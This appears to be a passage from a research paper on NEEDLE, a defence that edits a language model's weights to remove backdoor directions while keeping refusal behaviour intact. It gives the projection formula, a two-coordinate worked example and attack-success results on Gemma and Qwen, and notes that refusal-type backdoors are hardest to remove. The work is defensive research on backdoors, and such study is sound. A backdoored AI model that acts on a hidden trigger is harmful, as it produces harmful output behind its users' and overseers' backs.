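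NEEDLE protects refusals by changing the weights only in directions that don't affect them. Let $W$ be a matrix through which a layer writes to the hidden state, $b$ the backdoor direction with length 1, and $R$ a matrix whose four columns are refusal directions. The edited matrix is

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^\top)b.$$

The vector $u$ is the part of $b$ outside the refusal directions. The edit makes $b^\top W'$ zero and leaves $R^\top W'$ equal to $R^\top W$.

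Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, the refusal direction is $(1,0)$, the backdoor direction is $(0.6,0.8)$, and a layer writes $(1,1)$. Removing the backdoor direction in the usual way leaves $(0.16,-0.12)$, which reduces the refusal signal from 1 to 0.16. NEEDLE changes only the second coordinate and leaves $(1,-0.75)$, so the refusal signal is still 1 and the component along the backdoor direction is $0.6-0.6=0$.

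Across six attacks, NEEDLE lowered the average attack success rate to 1.67% on Gemma and 5.00% on Qwen. It also corrects small changes in the refusal signal that build up as it edits successive layers. With both safeguards, harmful responses for the insult backdoor rose by 5.83 percentage points instead of 14.01.

Backdoors that make the model refuse were the hardest for NEEDLE, with an ASR of up to 15.50% on Qwen. Their direction lies largely within the refusal directions that the method has to protect. The more a backdoor resembles ordinary refusal, the larger the edit needed to remove the backdoor while preserving ordinary refusal. In the two-coordinate example, if the backdoor direction were about $(0.99,0.14)$, NEEDLE would have to subtract roughly 8 from the second coordinate, compared with 1.75 before.
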